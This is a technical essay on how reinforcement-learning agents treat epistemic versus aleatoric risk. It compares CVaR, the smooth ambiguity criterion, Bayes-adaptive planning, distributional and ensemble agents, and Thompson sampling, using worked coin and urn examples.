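A common way to make a reinforcement-learning agent cautious is to use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst α share of outcomes. With α = 50%, the worst half of the predictive distribution is all zeros, so both actions have a CVaR of 0. But an agent that represents the two stages separately can apply CVaR to only one of them, and the choice of stage matters a lot.

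An agent can calculate the mean return in each model and then take the CVaR across models. E has means of 0 and 10, so its CVaR over the worst half is 0. C has a mean of 5 in both models, so its CVaR is 5. Alternatively, the agent can calculate the CVaR within each model and then average across models. E then has CVaRs of 0 and 10, which average 5, while C has a CVaR of 0 in both models. The agent therefore prefers C when it applies CVaR across models and E when it applies CVaR within them.

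| Criterion | Value of E | Value of C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility with u(x) = √x, in money | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Smooth criterion with linear u and φ(x) = √x, in money | 2.5 | 5 |
| Maxmin of expected return | 0 | 5 |
| 50% CVaR of the predictive distribution | 0 | 0 |
| 50% CVaR across models of the mean within each | 0 | 5 |
| Mean across models of the 50% CVaR within each | 5 | 0 |

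This pair suggests a general test, which is to move some of the uncertainty from the wheel to the race, while holding the agent's belief and the predictive distribution fixed, and see whether the value changes. The value falls if the agent penalises epistemic risk more heavily and rises if it penalises aleatoric risk more heavily, as it does when it averages the CVaRs computed within each model. An agent can depart from expected utility and still treat both risks alike, for example by using the CVaR of the predictive distribution, which depends only on the overall odds.

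Watching only how an agent handles E would not be enough, because the agent with u(x) = √x and the agent with φ(x) = √x would both swap E for a certain 2.5. They differ only in how they value C.

In the lever problem, "always pull left" and "toss a coin, then stay with one lever" have the same predictive distribution. Under the first policy, the chance of ending up with the better lever depends on which model is true, while under the second it is 50% in both models. An agent that would give up some return to swap the first policy for the second is ambiguity-averse.

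The test requires knowing the agent's belief, which can be a problem when we can only observe its choices. Marinacci shows that, under smoothness and concavity conditions, the best choice for an ambiguity-averse agent is also the best choice for an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a more pessimistic belief, one that puts more weight on the models in which that choice does badly. We therefore can't distinguish aversion from pessimism by observing a single decision, but it helps to offer both sides of the bet, as Ellsberg did. If an agent pays 0.444 for heads on coin B, it may just believe that the coin favours tails, but then it should pay 0.556 for tails. If it pays 0.444 for tails as well, pessimism about the coin can't explain both prices.

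A tie between E and C doesn't prove neutrality either. Some agents apply CVaR twice, first within each model and then across models. With α = 75%, this gives 3.33 for both E and C, the same as the CVaR of the predictive distribution. But suppose an action pays 10 with probability 1/4 in one model and 3/4 in the other. Its predictive distribution is again an even chance of 0 or 10, but the nested calculation gives 2.22. The agent penalises actions that spread their risk over both stages. Comparing only E and C would not reveal this, so a thorough test should also include some intermediate splits.

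An agent that treats the two risks identically may still prefer E if it can use what it learns in a later round. Suppose a risk-neutral agent has two rounds and can also choose a safe action that pays 5. If it starts with E, it learns which model is true, so it can repeat E after a 10 or play safe after a 0, for an average total of 12.5. If it starts with C, it learns nothing, and the average total is 10. To avoid mistaking this preference for a difference in how the agent treats the two risks, we should compare returns over the whole episode or use a decision after which the agent can no longer benefit from new information.

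### Which urn is the model?

The smooth criterion depends on which uncertainty the agent assigns to the race and which to the wheel. Epstein argues that this is a problem for the theory. In his first thought experiment, a normal urn holds one red ball and two others that are each blue or green. A draw from a second-order urn decides their colours. A ball marked r means one blue and one green, b means two blue, and g means two green. The second-order urn holds three balls. One is marked r, and the agent isn't told how many of the other two are marked b or g.

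People can bet on either urn. Epstein expects ambiguity-averse people to avoid blue and green in the normal urn, and b and g in the second-order urn. But if the models are the possible contents of the normal urn, a bet on the second-order urn is a bet on which model is true, and the theory's assumptions require ordinary expected utility for such bets, which rules out ambiguity aversion. Epstein argues that there is more reason for ambiguity aversion with the second-order urn than with the normal one, because the rules guarantee at least a 1/9 chance of drawing blue from the normal urn but no minimum chance of drawing b from the second-order urn.

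Epstein also questions whether φ describes a stable attitude of the agent. Suppose the second-order urn holds 90 balls, with 30 marked r, and someone then announces that at least 20 are marked b and at least 20 are marked g. This should make a bet on blue more attractive. But by symmetry, the agent's belief μ gives b and g equal weight both before and after the announcement, so μ doesn't change. In Epstein's setup, only a different φ can account for the change in value. If φ changes whenever the information does, we can learn little about behaviour in one setting from a φ measured in another. A designer then couldn't tune a learning agent's φ in a test environment and expect it to mean the same thing elsewhere.

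Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein's description leaves out the contents of the second-order urn, which the person has been told about. They treat those contents as the unknown model. In their version, the second-order urn holds six balls, exactly two of them marked r, which leaves five possible compositions. Across these compositions, the chance of drawing b ranges from 0 to 2/3, while the chance of drawing blue from the normal urn ranges only from 1/9 to 5/9.

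With φ(x) = √x and equal weights on the five compositions, a bet on red is worth 0.333, a bet on blue 0.312, and a bet on b 0.252. The agent therefore shows Ellsberg's pattern for both urns, and more strongly for the one it knows less about. Telling the agent that the second-order urn contains at least one b and one g rules out the two extreme compositions. This raises the value of a bet on blue to 0.327 without changing φ.

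Epstein anticipated a larger state space and objected that it makes the theory's assumption about bets on models impossible to refute, especially when the second-order urn is only imagined. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the assumption doesn't have to be testable in every situation, and that physical urns do allow a test. Their rule for choosing the states is to include everything relevant that the decision maker has been told. This seems a good answer to the urn example, but it makes behaviour depend heavily on the choice of models, since a designer who defines θ at a different level gets different behaviour from the same φ.

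### Does mixing two unknown urns help?

Epstein's second thought experiment uses bets on urns instead of bets on models. Two administrators who have no contact with each other each fill an urn with 50 red and blue balls. One bet pays if the ball drawn from urn 1 is red, and the other pays if the ball drawn from urn 2 is red. Is a coin toss between the two bets better than either bet alone?

Epstein thinks an ambiguity-averse person may see no benefit in mixing the two bets, because neither offsets the other. The maxmin criterion gives the same result. Suppose the share of red balls in each urn is either 0.2 or 0.8, with even odds and independently of the other urn. The worst case is 0.2 for each bet and also for the mixture, because both urns could have the lower share. With φ(x) = √x, however, the mixture is worth more than either bet (0.475 versus 0.45).

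Klibanoff and colleagues regard the improvement as sensible diversification. Half the time, one urn is good and the other is bad, so the mixture's chance of winning varies less across models than either bet's does. If the two urns had to have the same contents, mixing would not reduce this variation, and in the smooth model the benefit disappears. They compare ignoring this benefit to being so risk-averse that one sees no point in spreading money over independent investments. They also cite an experiment in which Robin Cubitt, Gijs van de Kuilen and Mukerji found evidence that ambiguity aversion goes together with a preference for such mixtures.

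### Two stages with known odds

Epstein's last objection returns to reduction. Suppose an agent has a belief μ about the contents of an urn, and someone announces that a machine filled the urn using exactly those probabilities. Epstein argues that the announcement should not change μ or φ. The agent will then still penalise the bet, even though the bet is now a two-stage lottery with known odds.

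Klibanoff and colleagues disagree about what μ should be. In their larger state space, the agent was unsure of the odds at first but has since learned them, so μ now assigns probability 1 to a single model and φ has no effect. In that model, the machine's random choice is part of the wheel's randomness.

In an experiment published in 2007, Yoram Halevy asked people to price bets on four urns. The first had equal numbers of red and black balls, and the second had unknown contents. A random draw with known odds determined the contents of the other two. The third was equally likely to have any number of red balls from 0 to 10, and the fourth had either all red or all black balls. People who reduce compound lotteries should price the third and fourth urns the same as the first. Halevy found that those who did so also tended to be ambiguity-neutral, while those who avoided the unknown urn tended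 not to reduce compound lotteries. This fits Seo's model well. But Mohammed Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Lætitia Placido found a weaker association in 2015, so at least some people seem to dislike unknown odds without being confused by two-stage lotteries.

A program that applies φ to whatever belief it receives can't by itself distinguish ambiguity from risk with known odds. Suppose a video game generates each level at random from a published list of probabilities, and the agent has to work out which level it is in. The uncertainty is epistemic because observations will reduce it. But the odds are known, so on Klibanoff and colleagues' account there is no ambiguity, and the choice of level is a risk like the spin of a roulette wheel. If the designer enters the published probabilities as μ and chooses a concave φ, the agent will still penalise the uncertainty.

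## Does a Bayes-adaptive agent treat epistemic risk differently?

A Bayes-adaptive agent accounts for its future learning when it plans, by working out what it would believe after each possible observation and how it would then act. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, studied how to compute such plans. The key step is to combine the environment's state s and the agent's belief over models μ into a single state (s, μ) of a larger decision process, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Researchers also call this pair a hyper-state, as in the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

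When the agent takes action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability

P(s′ | s, a, μ) = ∫ P(s′ | s, a, θ) dμ(θ)

This is the predictive distribution for one step. The agent then applies Bayes' rule to the transition it has just seen, which turns μ into a new belief μ′. Given s′, there is nothing random about this update. The best achievable value therefore satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the next reward and the values of the states that may follow. Murphy gives it in this form:

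V(s, μ) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, μ) V(s′, μ′) ]

where the sum runs over s′. If the agent doesn't know the rewards either, r(s, a) is the average reward under μ.

Coin B from the first section is an example. The agent starts with a uniform belief about the coin's bias, and after h heads and t tails its predictive probability of heads is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). These two counts determine the agent's belief, and each toss adds 1 to one of them.

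The models enter the Bellman equation only through an average, so at each step the agent plans as if it faced a roulette wheel with known odds. With only one toss, the two coins therefore have equal value, as they did in the first section.

The agent is also ambiguity-neutral over whole episodes. A policy's expected return in the Bayes-adaptive MDP is Σ μ(θ) · E[G | θ, π], which is Anscombe and Aumann's average of averages with a linear utility. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Bayes-optimality* both call this objective ambiguity-neutral.

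But coins with the same chance of heads on one toss can have different chances over several tosses, as the bet on two heads in a row showed. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) compares an agent that is sure a coin lands heads 2/3 of the time with an agent that thinks the coin always lands heads (probability 2/3) or always lands tails (probability 1/3). Both agents assign tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss, but the first assigns ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, and the second assigns it 1 in 3. This difference affects a Bayes-adaptive agent through μ′ and can make the agent seem to like or dislike epistemic risk.

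### Choosing the unknown coin to learn about it

Suppose the agent bets on two tosses, can choose either coin each time, and earns 1 for each head. Using coin A twice is worth 1. If the agent starts with coin B, it expects 1/2 from the first toss. After heads, the predictive chance of another head is 2/3, so it keeps coin B. After tails, the chance is only 1/3, so it switches to coin A. This plan is worth

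1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 13/12

Starting with coin A and then trying coin B is worth only 1, because the agent has no later toss on which to use what it learns.

The extra 1/12 equals the epistemic variance of coin B. If a coin's bias has mean 1/2 and variance v under the agent's belief, then after one head the predictive chance of another is 1/2 + 2v. The agent gets this higher chance half the time, so the plan is worth 1 + v. The coin that has either two heads or two tails has v = 1/4, so the plan is worth 1.25. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) compare this coin with a fair one in *The Neural Testbed* and recommend the same plan of trying the unknown coin and keeping it only after heads.

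In *Sensitivity analysis of a sequential decision problem with learning*, Scarsini and Müller find a related effect in games where the player guesses heads or tails before each toss. If the player's belief about the coin's bias is a beta distribution (the uniform distribution is one example), a riskier belief gives higher expected winnings.

The agent prefers coin B for the first toss only because it can switch coins afterward. If it had to use the same coin twice, coin B would be worth 1 again. With the option to switch, it would choose coin B even over a coin with a known 55% chance of heads, and would be indifferent only if the known chance were 5/9. Its utility is linear and it applies no φ, so it is not ambiguity-seeking, although an observer who saw only the first choice might think it was.

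The information becomes more valuable as the game gets longer. In a very long game, the agent can learn coin B's bias almost exactly and then use the better coin, which gives an average of 5/8 of a head per toss. However, as *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) points out, the best policy for a belief need not be the best policy for the true environment. If coin B lands heads 30% of the time, the two-toss plan averages 0.74 heads, fewer than the agent would have averaged with coin A. Starting with coin B was still the right choice given what the agent knew.

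Ni and colleagues tested a similar choice with a belief learned from data. Their dataset contained many plays of one slot-machine arm, which gave a reward half the time, and no plays of a second arm. They trained a set of reward models on these data, and the models disagreed roughly ten times as much on the second arm as on the first. An agent trained to maximise the average return across these models tried the unseen arm before settling on the one that seemed better. Over 100 rounds, trying the unseen arm reduced the agent's return slightly when that arm was worse and increased it by much more when that arm was better. An agent penalised heavily enough for disagreement between the models always stayed with the known arm.

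### Being stuck with one coin

Now suppose the agent must choose a coin at the start and use it for all N tosses. Coin B's total then has the variance given in the first section, an aleatoric part plus an epistemic one:

Var(G) = N/6 + N²/12

For coin A, the variance is N/4. The coins have the same variance when N = 1, but at N = 100 the variance is 850 for coin B and 25 for coin A. Coin B's variance is larger because an unexpectedly low bias affects every toss in the same direction, while luck on individual tosses tends to cancel out.

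Halevy and Feltkamp (2005), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, work out the full distribution. With a uniform belief, every total from 0 to N heads is equally likely. This distribution has the same mean as coin A's but is more spread out, in a sense that makes every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser prefer coin A. For example, an agent with utility u(G) = √G would pay 49.9 for 100 tosses of coin A but only 44.2 for 100 tosses of coin B. For a single toss, it would pay the same for either coin.

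This looks like ambiguity aversion, but the agent reduces compound lotteries and uses a single utility function for both kinds of risk. It prefers coin A because the two totals have different predictive distributions. (To plan with a curved u, the agent also needs to keep track of the reward it has collected so far, and apply u at the end of the episode. The Bellman equation above adds up rewards, so it covers only linear utility.)

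Halevy and Feltkamp suggest that this could explain how people choose between Ellsberg's urns. In everyday life, one decision often exposes us to several related risks. Someone who buys a used car takes on the repair costs of all its parts, which tend to be high or low together because they depend on the car's condition. People used to such decisions may apply the same caution to a single draw from an urn. Even a small chance of facing several related draws would break the tie in favour of the known urn. But the effect is limited. With two draws and a uniform belief, anyone who prefers more money to less would choose the unknown urn over a known urn with 42 or fewer winning balls out of 100.

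The argument can fail if the agent can alternate its bets, as Halevy and Feltkamp acknowledge. Suppose the agent bets on heads for the odd tosses of coin B and on tails for the even ones. Its expected total over 100 tosses is then 50 whatever the bias is, so the epistemic part of the variance disappears and only the aleatoric part, 16.7, remains. This is less than coin A's variance of 25, so a risk-averse agent should choose the unknown coin.

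Learning can also reverse the preference. In *Even Risk-Averters May Love Risk*, Scarsini and Müller consider a player who must choose one coin for the whole game and then bet on each toss. The best coin depends partly on whether the player sees each result before the next bet, and even a risk-averse player may choose the riskier coin. Suppose the player guesses heads for the first toss of coin B, then guesses that the second toss will match the first. The second guess is right with probability 2/3, so there is a 1/3 chance of two correct guesses and a 1/6 chance of none. With coin A, both chances are 1/4, so every player who prefers more money to less should choose coin B.

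The next table shows how an agent with u(G) = √G values three policies for two tosses in the earlier game where only heads pay.

| Policy | Chance of 0, 1 and 2 heads | Mean | Value with u(G) = √G, in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin A twice | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Coin B twice | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Coin B, then coin A if it lands tails | 1/4, 5/12, 1/3 | 13/12 | 0.79 |

The agent avoids coin B if it can't switch coins and starts with coin B if it can. Its belief and utility function are the same in both cases, and it is ambiguity-neutral in both. So we can't infer an agent's attitude to ambiguity just from whether it avoids the unknown coin or tries it first. To infer that attitude, we need to apply the previous section's test to total returns.

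### What gets lost in approximation

Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is rarely possible. A belief about one coin needs two counts, but a simple belief about an environment with ten states and two actions needs 200, one for each possible transition. The planner then has to consider every combination of counts it could reach.

A common shortcut is the mean MDP, which *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) describes as fixing the belief during planning. The agent averages the models into a single set of transition probabilities, plans as if these were correct, and updates its belief only when new data arrive. In the two-toss game, it plans as if coin B has a 1/2 chance of heads on the second toss, whatever happens on the first. Every plan is then worth 1, so the agent no longer has a reason to start with coin B.

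This can also matter in games much longer than two tosses. If the known coin lands heads 51% of the time, the mean-MDP agent always prefers it to coin B, whose predictive chance is 50%, so it never tosses coin B or finds out whether it is better. In a very long game it averages 0.51 heads per toss, while a Bayes-adaptive agent would average about 0.63. Ma and Lee's algorithm compensates by giving the agent an extra reward for visiting parts of the environment it is uncertain about.

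The mean MDP also leaves out the risk of being stuck with a bad coin. It treats 100 tosses of coin B as independent tosses of a fair coin, as if each toss used a new random coin. This gives a variance of 25 instead of 850, so a risk-averse agent that plans this way is indifferent between the coins.

Another shortcut, a planning algorithm by Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, estimates the value of each action separately in every model. It therefore accounts for the fact that a low bias would affect all 100 tosses. But it holds the belief fixed and chooses actions without using earlier outcomes in the episode, so it misses the benefit of switching coins after tails.

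An agent can also approximate the full Bayes-adaptive plan by sampling possible futures instead of listing them all, as in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012). Another approach, used in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is to train a neural network on many related tasks so that it learns to update its belief approximately.

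How well these methods work depends on whether the approximate belief captures how outcomes are related. Osband and colleagues compared seven ways of training neural networks to make predictions. The errors on single predictions were almost identical, between 0.122 and 0.130, but the errors on joint predictions of ten outcomes ranged from 0.95 to 1.38. Performance on a decision task was closely related to the quality of the joint predictions but had no significant correlation with the quality of the single ones. This fits the example of the two coins, since an agent that predicts each toss well may still not know that one toss tells it something about the next.

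### Where to apply the risk aversion

Designers who want a more cautious Bayes-adaptive agent have to decide where the caution enters the calculation. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis consider two options. The agent can apply a utility function to the return it actually receives, or to the expected return in each model:

∫ E[u(G) | θ, π] dμ(θ)  or  ∫ φ(E[G | θ, π]) dμ(θ)

They describe the formula on the left as sensitive only to the randomness within models. That is true if the agent knows the model, but with a belief over several models the formula penalises both kinds of risk. Consider 100 tosses of the coin with either two heads or two tails. There is no randomness within either model, so an agent that cared only about aleatoric risk would value the tosses at their mean of 50. But with u(G) = √G, the formula gives them a value of 25. It is the expected utility of the predictive distribution,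 so it does not distinguish between the two sources of risk.

The formula on the right does separate epistemic from aleatoric risk. It is the smooth ambiguity criterion with a linear u, so only differences between the models' expected returns count as risk. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use an exponential function and adjust its curvature to make the agent cautious or adventurous about its ignorance. The agent ignores luck within a model, so however strongly it dislikes epistemic risk, it would accept a single toss of coin A for 100 or nothing as readily as a certain 50.

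The same choice arises with CVaR. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also define an epistemic CVaR, which averages a policy's expected return over the worst share of models. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) instead applies CVaR to the total return in the Bayes-adaptive MDP. The table compares these options for agents that must keep the same coin throughout, with α = 20%. Values for the square-root functions are in money.

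| Criterion | 1 toss of A | 1 toss of B | 100 tosses of A | 100 tosses of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Square root of the return | 0.25 | 0.25 | 49.9 | 44.2 |
| CVaR of the return | 0 | 0 | 43.0 | 9.6 |
| Square root of each model's expected return | 0.5 | 0.444 | 50 | 44.4 |
| CVaR of the models' expected returns | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 | 10 |

On a single toss, only the criteria in the last two rows distinguish the coins. Over 100 tosses, the two square-root agents behave almost identically, although one is ambiguity-neutral and the other is ambiguity-averse. Luck averages out over a long run, so the return ends up close to its expected value in the true model, and it makes little difference whether the agent takes the square root of the return or of its expected value. An engineer who tested both agents only on long runs could easily confuse them.

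CVaR of the return covers both risks. Rigter and colleagues prove that it equals the expected return against an imaginary adversary who can raise the probability of bad models, of bad transitions within each model, or both. For any complete history in any model, the factors by which the adversary changes these probabilities can multiply to at most 1/α. With α = 20%, the adversary could make a bad model five times as likely and leave the transitions alone, or use some of that factor of five on the transitions. With coin A there is only one model, so the adversary can only change the probabilities of the tosses.

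Rigter and colleagues accurately describe the resulting agent as averse to both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. But the agent doesn't give epistemic risk any extra weight, because its criterion is the CVaR of the predictive distribution, which is ambiguity-neutral (see the previous section).

The algorithm searches possible futures while tracking the history and the adversary's remaining allowance. One test is a betting game with six rounds. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each round. It doesn't know its chance of winning, but under its initial belief, the average chance is 10/11.

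With α = 3%, the new algorithm hardly bet at all and averaged 9.98 over its worst 3% of episodes. A planner that optimised the same criterion in the mean MDP averaged 0 over its worst 3% because, according to Rigter and colleagues, it underestimated the chance of losing repeatedly. The chance of losing all six rounds is about 1 in 1.8 million in the mean MDP but 1.9% under the actual belief, because a first loss suggests that the game is a bad one and that more losses will follow. Episodes with six losses make up most of the worst 3%.

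With α = 20%, such runs are a much smaller part of what the criterion measures, and the gap almost closed, with the new algorithm scoring 20.1 and the mean-MDP planner 19.3. The gap was larger in a driving task with unknown travel times on four types of road, where the new algorithm scored 27.8 and the mean-MDP planner 20.4 at the same α. An agent that maximised the average return scored 21.5 on this measure, slightly better than the mean-MDP planner, even though that planner was meant to be cautious.

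## What do ensemble and distributional agents keep apart?

An agent that learns to play video games from screen images can't plan with an exact belief over models the way a Bayes-adaptive agent does. Many such agents learn no model and instead train a neural network to estimate the return of each action directly. Two families of these agents each represent one stage of the two-stage bet. Distributional agents learn how the return varies by chance, which corresponds to the roulette wheel. Ensemble agents train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of ignorance, which corresponds to the horse race.

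### Learning the roulette wheel

DQN estimates only the expected return of each action. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this number with a full distribution. Let G(s, a) be the random return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The distributional Bellman equation is

G(s, a) =ᴰ R(s, a) + γ G(S′, A′)

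where =ᴰ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The reward R, the next state S′, the next action A′ and the return from there on are all random. To learn from this equation, the agent takes its predicted distribution for the next state, shrinks it by γ, shifts it by the reward, and moves its prediction for the current state towards the result.

For a fixed policy, Bellemare and colleagues proved that repeating this step brings any starting guess steadily closer to the true distribution of returns. Learning is less stable when the policy also changes. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between a certain return of 0 and an even chance of 1 + ε or −1 + ε, for a tiny ε. The gamble is better by ε on average. But if the agent underestimates it by 2ε, it switches to the certain 0, and its predicted distribution collapses from two points to one, which removes all the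 predicted risk while hardly changing the expected return.

Bellemare and colleagues emphasise that the distribution describes randomness in the agent's interactions with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment. In Anscombe and Aumann's terms, the agent learns the roulette lottery for a single state of the world, the model its data suggest.

Suppose a distributional agent has tossed coin B ten times, seen six heads, and fitted these data exactly. It predicts the next 100 tosses as if the bias were 0.6, which gives the number of heads a standard deviation of 4.9. A Bayesian agent that started with a uniform belief would predict a standard deviation of 14.5, because the true bias could still be well above or below 0.6. If both agents use a 20% CVaR to be cautious, the distributional agent values the tosses at about 53 and the Bayesian agent at about 38. The distributional agent's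 value is higher because its caution covers only the randomness of the tosses and ignores uncertainty about the bias.

The equation misses the extra spread because it treats the reward and the later return as independent once the next state is known. When the agent is uncertain about coin B's bias, the two are correlated, because a low bias would reduce both. Adding the agent's belief about the bias to the state, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, would account for this correlation, but ordinary distributional agents don't do this.

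### A wide prediction is not a belief

A distributional agent may predict a wide range of returns early in training, before it has learned much. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, gives good reasons not to read this spread as epistemic uncertainty.

The study trained three kinds of distributional agent on small versions of three Atari games. C51 learns the probabilities of a fixed grid of returns, QR-DQN learns the returns at a fixed set of quantiles, and IQN can predict the return at any quantile. From selected points in each game, Prasad restarted play 2,000 times for each of the agent's two best actions and compared the actual returns with the predicted distributions. The comparison focused on states where the agent predicted a risk trade-off, meaning that neither action looked better at every quantile. In the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs,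 the actual returns contradicted between 40% and 95% of the trade-offs, depending on the game and the algorithm, and confirmed none.

In some Breakout states, the agent had already lost the ball and all 2,000 restarts gave exactly the same return, but it still predicted wide distributions that differed between the two actions.

The largest predicted trade-offs grew during training in all 15 runs where Prasad measured this. If this spread were a belief, it should have shrunk as data came in. The trade-offs also depended heavily on the random seed. Other agents trained on the same game with different seeds typically reproduced only about 4% of the size of a large predicted trade-off. Prasad attributes the spread to the training process, including targets that move as the policy changes, so on this account it measures neither chance in the environment nor ignorance about it.

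The agents can learn real risks in simpler settings. In a test corridor where every step offered a safe reward or a gamble with the same mean, the audit confirmed 97% of the predictions it checked. The Atari-style games also seem to contain few real trade-offs between the best two actions, which helps explain why the audit found none. Acting on the predictions can still do harm. When QR-DQN used CVaR to choose between actions in its most strongly flagged states, it picked the safer one 81% of the time in Breakout, compared with 44% when it chose by average return. In Seaquest, CVaR picked the safer action only 34% of the time, compared with 63% for average return.

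### Networks as samples from the belief

An ensemble represents epistemic uncertainty by training several networks, each of which could be right. Lu and colleagues describe the members of ensemble-DQN as covering the range of statistically plausible estimates of the best achievable return. If the members were independent samples from the distribution implied by the belief μ, the share of members that favour an action would approximate the probability that it is the best one.

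The bootstrap is one way to create such samples. Each member gets its own dataset, drawn at random from the original data with replacement, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. If coin B landed heads in six of ten tosses, one member's dataset might contain seven heads and another's four. Across the ensemble, the members' estimates of the bias would have a standard deviation of 0.155, close to the Bayesian agent's 0.137.

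The bootstrap works less well with very little data. After two tosses that both land heads, every resampled dataset contains two heads, so all the members estimate a bias of 1 and the standard deviation across them is 0. The Bayesian agent would still have a standard deviation of 0.19. If the agent has never tried an action, it has no data to resample for that action.

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) addresses this by starting each ensemble member with different random weights, which serve as a prior belief. The agent has several output "heads" on one shared network, and each head learns from its own earlier predictions, so small initial differences can grow. In the main Atari experiments, all ten heads trained on the same data because resampling made little difference to performance. Their disagreement therefore came from the starting weights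 and the training process rather than from bootstrap resampling. Osband and colleagues say that random starting weights were enough for their experiments but won't always be.

The average of the members' estimates can also exceed the value of an act, because each estimate is for an agent that goes on to act as if that member were right. In the ten-round lever problem from the second section, suppose one member has learned θ₁, in which the left lever is better, and another has learned θ₂, in which the right one is. The θ₁ member's estimate for pulling left first is 0.8 + 9 × 0.8 = 8. The θ₂ member's estimate is 0.2 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.4, because the agent would pull right from then on. The average is 7.7, but the best policy that has to learn which lever is better earns only 7.21 on average.

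The average is too high because each member's estimate assumes the agent already knows that member's model is true. An act in Anscombe and Aumann's sense requires one policy for all the models, since the agent can't choose a policy that depends on which model is true. Actor-critic methods come closer to this because they train a policy (the actor) and one or more estimates of its returns (the critics), so all the critics in an ensemble can evaluate the same policy.

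### When disagreement and ignorance come apart

Ensemble members can agree even when epistemic uncertainty is high. Networks with similar designs, trained on the same data, may make the same predictions about states absent from that data. To prevent this, *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a study of electricity grids, adds a training penalty that pushes the critics' average predictions apart. This keeps the ensemble diverse, but the amount of disagreement then depends partly on the penalty strength the designer chooses.

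Ensemble members can also disagree when there is little left to learn. In *Ensemble-MIX* (2025), which trains several agents that act in the same environment, disagreement within an ensemble comes from both unfamiliarity with the other agents and the randomness of their actions. More data would reduce only the unfamiliarity. An agent that treats all this disagreement as epistemic will overestimate how much it can learn.

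Averaging an ensemble doesn't always correct poor estimates of chance either. When Prasad averaged the predicted quantiles of five networks, the share of refuted trade-offs fell from 95% to 57% in one game but only from 100% to 98% in another.

### One ensemble, several attitudes

Suppose the four members of an ensemble all value a safe action at 5, but value a risky action at 9, 7, 4 and 2. These values are the agent's beliefs, and its choice also depends on how it combines them.

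| Decision rule | Safe action | Risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5.5 | Risky |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 5 | 8.2 | Risky |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 5 | 2.8 | Safe |
| Minimum | 5 | 2 | Safe |
| Smooth criterion with φ(x) = √x | 5 | 5.13 | Risky |
| Follow one member at random | 5 | 9, 7, 4 or 2 | Risky half the time |

Averaging the members' estimates is ambiguity-neutral, adding a standard deviation is ambiguity-seeking, and subtracting one is ambiguity-averse. Taking the minimum applies the maxmin criterion, with the members as the set of models. The decision rule sets the agent's attitude to ambiguity, so a designer can change that attitude without retraining the networks. The smooth criterion in the table is also ambiguity-averse, but its penalty of 0.37 is smaller than the risky action's average advantage of 0.5, so the agent still takes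 the risky action. With φ(x) = −e^(−κx), it would switch to the safe action at a κ of about 0.14.

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly separates the two steps. It first treats the ensemble as a probability distribution over the values of all the actions, then uses a rule to turn this distribution into a set of values to guard against. SAC-N, an earlier algorithm that values each action by the lowest of N estimates, is a special case of this method.

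Keeping the values of all the actions together can matter. In the second section, a worst-case agent valued a coin toss between the levers at 2 if it judged each lever separately, and at 5 if it judged the toss as a whole. An agent that keeps only the minimum value of each action can't calculate the 5.

Designers sometimes choose a pessimistic rule to correct a bias in learning rather than to make the agent cautious. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, explains that many actor-critic methods subtract a measure of disagreement for this reason. As the actor improves, it tends to select actions whose values the critic has overestimated, and the errors then feed into later estimates. The penalty counteracts this, but it also makes the agent ambiguity-averse. Özalp objects that the penalty discourages the agent from visiting unfamiliar states.

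Özalp's alternative uses a single critic and penalises the spread of its one-step learning targets, which the paper calls aleatoric uncertainty. But this spread includes variation caused by changes in the agent's policy during training, which can occur even in a deterministic environment. That variation isn't aleatoric if the term means chance that remains when the model is known. So an agent that doesn't penalise disagreement between critics can still penalise something other than chance in its environment.

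### Thompson sampling

Following one ensemble member at random is an approximate form of Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for assigning patients to treatments. The agent draws one model from its belief and takes the action that is best in that model. It therefore chooses each action with the probability that the action is best, which *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes as "probability matching".

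In the four-member example, this means an even lottery over the two actions, with an expected return of 5.25. If only the current decision mattered, an ambiguity-neutral agent would do better to choose the risky action, which has an expected return of 5.5. An ambiguity-averse agent could have a reason to randomise. If φ(x) = √x and the draw comes after the race, the even lottery is worth 5.16, slightly more than either action alone. But the best odds would depend on φ and on the size of each estimate.

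Thompson sampling doesn't use either of these. If the most optimistic member raised its estimate of the risky action from 9 to 90, the average would rise from 5.5 to 25.75, but the agent would still choose that action half the time. The same would be true if both optimistic members lowered their estimates to 5.01, which would reduce the average to about 4. An agent that picks the most valuable action randomises only if actions tie or if it gains from hedging, and no sensible measure of value would keep the odds at one half through all these changes. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that the agent believes it is best, and doesn't maximise any value of the action.

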